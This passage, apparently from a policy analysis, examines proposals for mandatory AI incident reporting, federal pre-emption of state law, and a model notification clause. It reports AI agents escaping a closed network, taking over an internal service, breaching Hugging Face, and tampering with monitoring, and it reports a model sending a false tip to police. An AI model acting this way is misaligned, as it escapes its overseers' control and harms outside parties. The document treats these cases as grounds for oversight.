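| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Private verifiers; approval before release | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | — |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | By CAISI, without power to block | Yes, based on state laws |
| OpenAI's request on SB 53 | Company proposal | Monitoring, with no government test | Keeps the existing duty |
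| Microsoft's framework | Company proposal | By governments, before release | Yes, for defined critical incidents |
| White House task force | Demand made; Emil Michael is designing the process | None in the demand | "Immediately" |
| Manchester Compact | British plan for 2027 | Independent checks | Disclosure of risks and incidents |

The task force's demand is the only new American measure in the table that developers already face. Hoefer mentions no statute or penalty behind it, so for now it resembles the summer's informal pressure. If Michael's process specifies a recipient and a list of events, companies could follow it within weeks, but it would still need a statute to bind a developer that refused.

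The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the Manchester Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency, so there are no terms to judge yet. Microsoft's framework suggests some practical measures for such an arrangement, including a national contact point in each country, secure channels for notices, and common fields for incident reports. If xAI's imagined break-in targeted a British company's systems, the American contact could then warn the British one the same day.

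None of the American bills is close to becoming law. No AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect only 18 months later, in September 2028.

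### The case against a mandate

One objection is that only large companies can afford to comply. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's request to California could create a "moat" around established developers. Some of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which says its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and told California's governor in 2025 that early-stage teams often could not absorb the costs of compliance. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

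The objection is strong against monitoring and audits but much weaker against a short notice, which takes an engineer an hour or two to write. The FRONTIER Act also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the July bill's penalties would hit small firms harder. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report two weeks late could cost $14 million. A start-up with one large model might not survive a fine that OpenAI could easily pay. Lawmakers could set the maximum fine as a share of revenue and keep the duty to report the same for everyone.

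Open models are harder to cover with a reporting rule because their developers can't see what strangers do with them. The rule should therefore cover only the events that the developer learns about, and the company running the agent should have its own duty to report. Such a rule would not restrict the release of open models, which matters because defenders use them too. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack on its systems because closed American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need models they can use without asking permission, which is a serious argument against restricting the release of open models.

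Opponents also warn that mandates become licensing in effect. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute already sees a de facto licensing regime in the White House's informal requests, and a statute could make it permanent. The bills give his view some support. The MONITOR Act would explicitly require approval before release. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is closer to registration than licensing because officials would not judge the model, but a later Congress could easily add conditions.

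Yet a statute can also restrain officials. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July bill would have been the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government would have had to justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive. A developer worried about licensing might reasonably prefer the bill to the current arrangement. In any case, an incident report is filed after the event and requires no approval.

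The best objection to a law is that it could lock in definitions before anyone understands the incidents. Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Londono, at the Cato Institute, sees the companies' September commitment as a step towards a self-regulatory standard, which companies could revise without waiting for Congress. As a middle course, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that developers could join voluntarily at first and would have to join once its safety assessments proved reliable.

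The July FRONTIER Act gets this partly wrong. The under secretary could add questions to the incident report and raise the computing threshold, but could not lower the threshold or change the four categories of incident. If engineers learned to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring it under the law. A better bill would set the duty to report in statute and let the agency revise the list of reportable events after public consultation.

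### The case that voluntary terms fail when they matter most

Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the Hugging Face breach by calling for compulsory independent tests, "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" and international cooperation. His unanswered questions to Anthropic support the demand for mandatory disclosure, since a member of Congress can't compel an answer by letter.

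A voluntary promise to report incidents is least reliable for the most serious ones, because disclosing them harms the company most. A developer will gladly report a harmless escape that makes its monitoring look good. If an agent had damaged a hospital's network, the developer's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible, and a memorandum would not let CAISI compel it to say more. California alleges a gap between OpenAI's public disclosures and its answers to investigators, which suggests the problem is more than theoretical.

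A testing mandate would not fix the problem either. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who said in 2025 that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough" and urged lawmakers to add reports of harmful events. The bill, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would have given Congress annual updates. If an agency had learned of the first escapes at OpenAI a year after they happened, it would have been too late to help Hugging Face.

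Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the White House to publish its framework, also criticised the July FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation and would have overridden state safeguards.

On balance, the case for requiring a short incident report is stronger than the case against it. The objections about cost and licensing apply mostly to tests, audits and approvals, which lawmakers can debate separately. The worry about definitions is a good reason to let an agency revise them.

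### Whether federal law should replace state law

Congress has been more divided over pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, than over incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that one national standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". After one serious breach, a developer might have to file under different deadlines in California, New York and Illinois while its engineers are still trying to contain the damage.

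The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have overridden California's law on training data summaries, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft. LawAI, the institute where Arnold and Llerena work, called it the best attempt at a federal framework so far but said it should not pass without narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

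The July FRONTIER Act was narrower and would have overridden state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones it would override. States would have kept their general laws, so California could probably still have brought its case against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. State attorneys general could also have chosen to receive the federal reports and to sue developers that failed to file them.

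On incident reporting alone, California would have gained from the exchange. The deadline would have fallen from 15 days to 72 hours, and the new definition of an incident would probably have included the Hugging Face breach, which California's excluded. But Khan warns that Congress could pre-empt working state laws before the federal system replacing them is ready. The July bill gave the under secretary 180 days to set up a way to submit reports. If pre-emption had begun on the day the bill became law, developers might have had no one to report to for six months.

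None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. This leaves states free to experiment but brings back duplicate reports. Congress could prevent most of the duplication without pre-emption by creating one federal form that states must accept, while letting them require reports of more events. If Congress insists on pre-emption, it should take effect only after the federal office has started receiving reports.

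CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more modest state bills, which resembled what companies already did, became law while stronger ones failed. A federal law based on the states' consensus would therefore have the same high thresholds.

### A model clause

A testing agreement can include a notification clause while legislators are still debating a law. The clause below is an example, in which "the Institute" means the government testing body, such as CAISI or UK AISI.

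1. The Developer will notify the Institute when an AI agent that it or its contractor runs enters a computer system or account without the owner's permission, reaches a network closed to it, disables or falsifies monitoring, or sends anything to an outside person or organisation that the Developer has not approved as a recipient. It will also give notice when anyone copies a frontier model's weights without authority. The clause covers training, testing, internal use and public products.
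2. The Developer will send a first notice within 24 hours if harm may be continuing, and otherwise within 72 hours. Time runs from when its staff or contractor knew the facts, or would have known them by reading their own alerts with reasonable care. The notice will give the model, the time, the affected system and whether the event continues. The cause may be "unknown".
3. The Developer will correct the notice as it learns more and send a full report on causes and repairs within 60 days of the first notice.
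4. The Developer will send the first notice to the Institute's duty officer and to every affected party it can identify. The Institute will acknowledge it within one day and decide within three days whether to warn others.
5. The Institute will keep reports confidential but may give anyone at risk the technical details they need to protect themselves. No other confidentiality term will stop either party from warning a victim.
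6. If the event happens in a test that the Institute runs, the Institute will take on these duties, notify the Developer, and send its full report to a reviewer outside the Institute.

The last paragraph responds to the accident in UK AISI's July evaluation. Without it, an institute that caused an accident would be the only official recipient of the report on it. The clause does not limit what plaintiffs can use in court, because an agreement between two parties can't bind a judge, so that protection requires a statute.

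### The clause applied to two incidents

In the Hugging Face case, an internal team at OpenAI noticed around 26 May that agents had reached the internet from a closed environment. Under the clause, CAISI would have received a notice by about 29 May, six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to send it even though the managers did not understand the agents' messages, because the trigger depends only on which network the agents reached. OpenAI would have had to send another notice by 8 July, after staff found that agents had taken over an internal service.

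The clause might still have failed to prevent the breach. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and CAISI could only have asked it to stop. Hugging Face would have received no warning, because nobody yet knew it would become an affected party. A statute might not have helped either. The July FRONTIER Act allowed emergency orders only for an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does, and a few escaped agents in May would hardly have met that standard. To prevent incidents, a regulator would need a smaller power, such as ordering a developer to pause one test for a week.

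The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police is a harder case. The clause would cover it, regardless of the model's small size, because Anthropic had not approved the police as a recipient, even though it had told the model to invent its own tasks. But no alert is known to have gone unread before Anthropic found the tip in late September, so under the clause the police would have been notified only about a week earlier.

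A monthly search of transcripts from agents with access to live websites could have found the tip by mid-August. The drafter would have to specify that the search covers minor events, which Anthropic's large review had missed. The search would cost far more than the notices, and a developer might refuse to sign an agreement that required it. A developer could also leave the agreement after an incident and claim that it no longer had to report, so the clause should still apply to everything that happened before the developer left.
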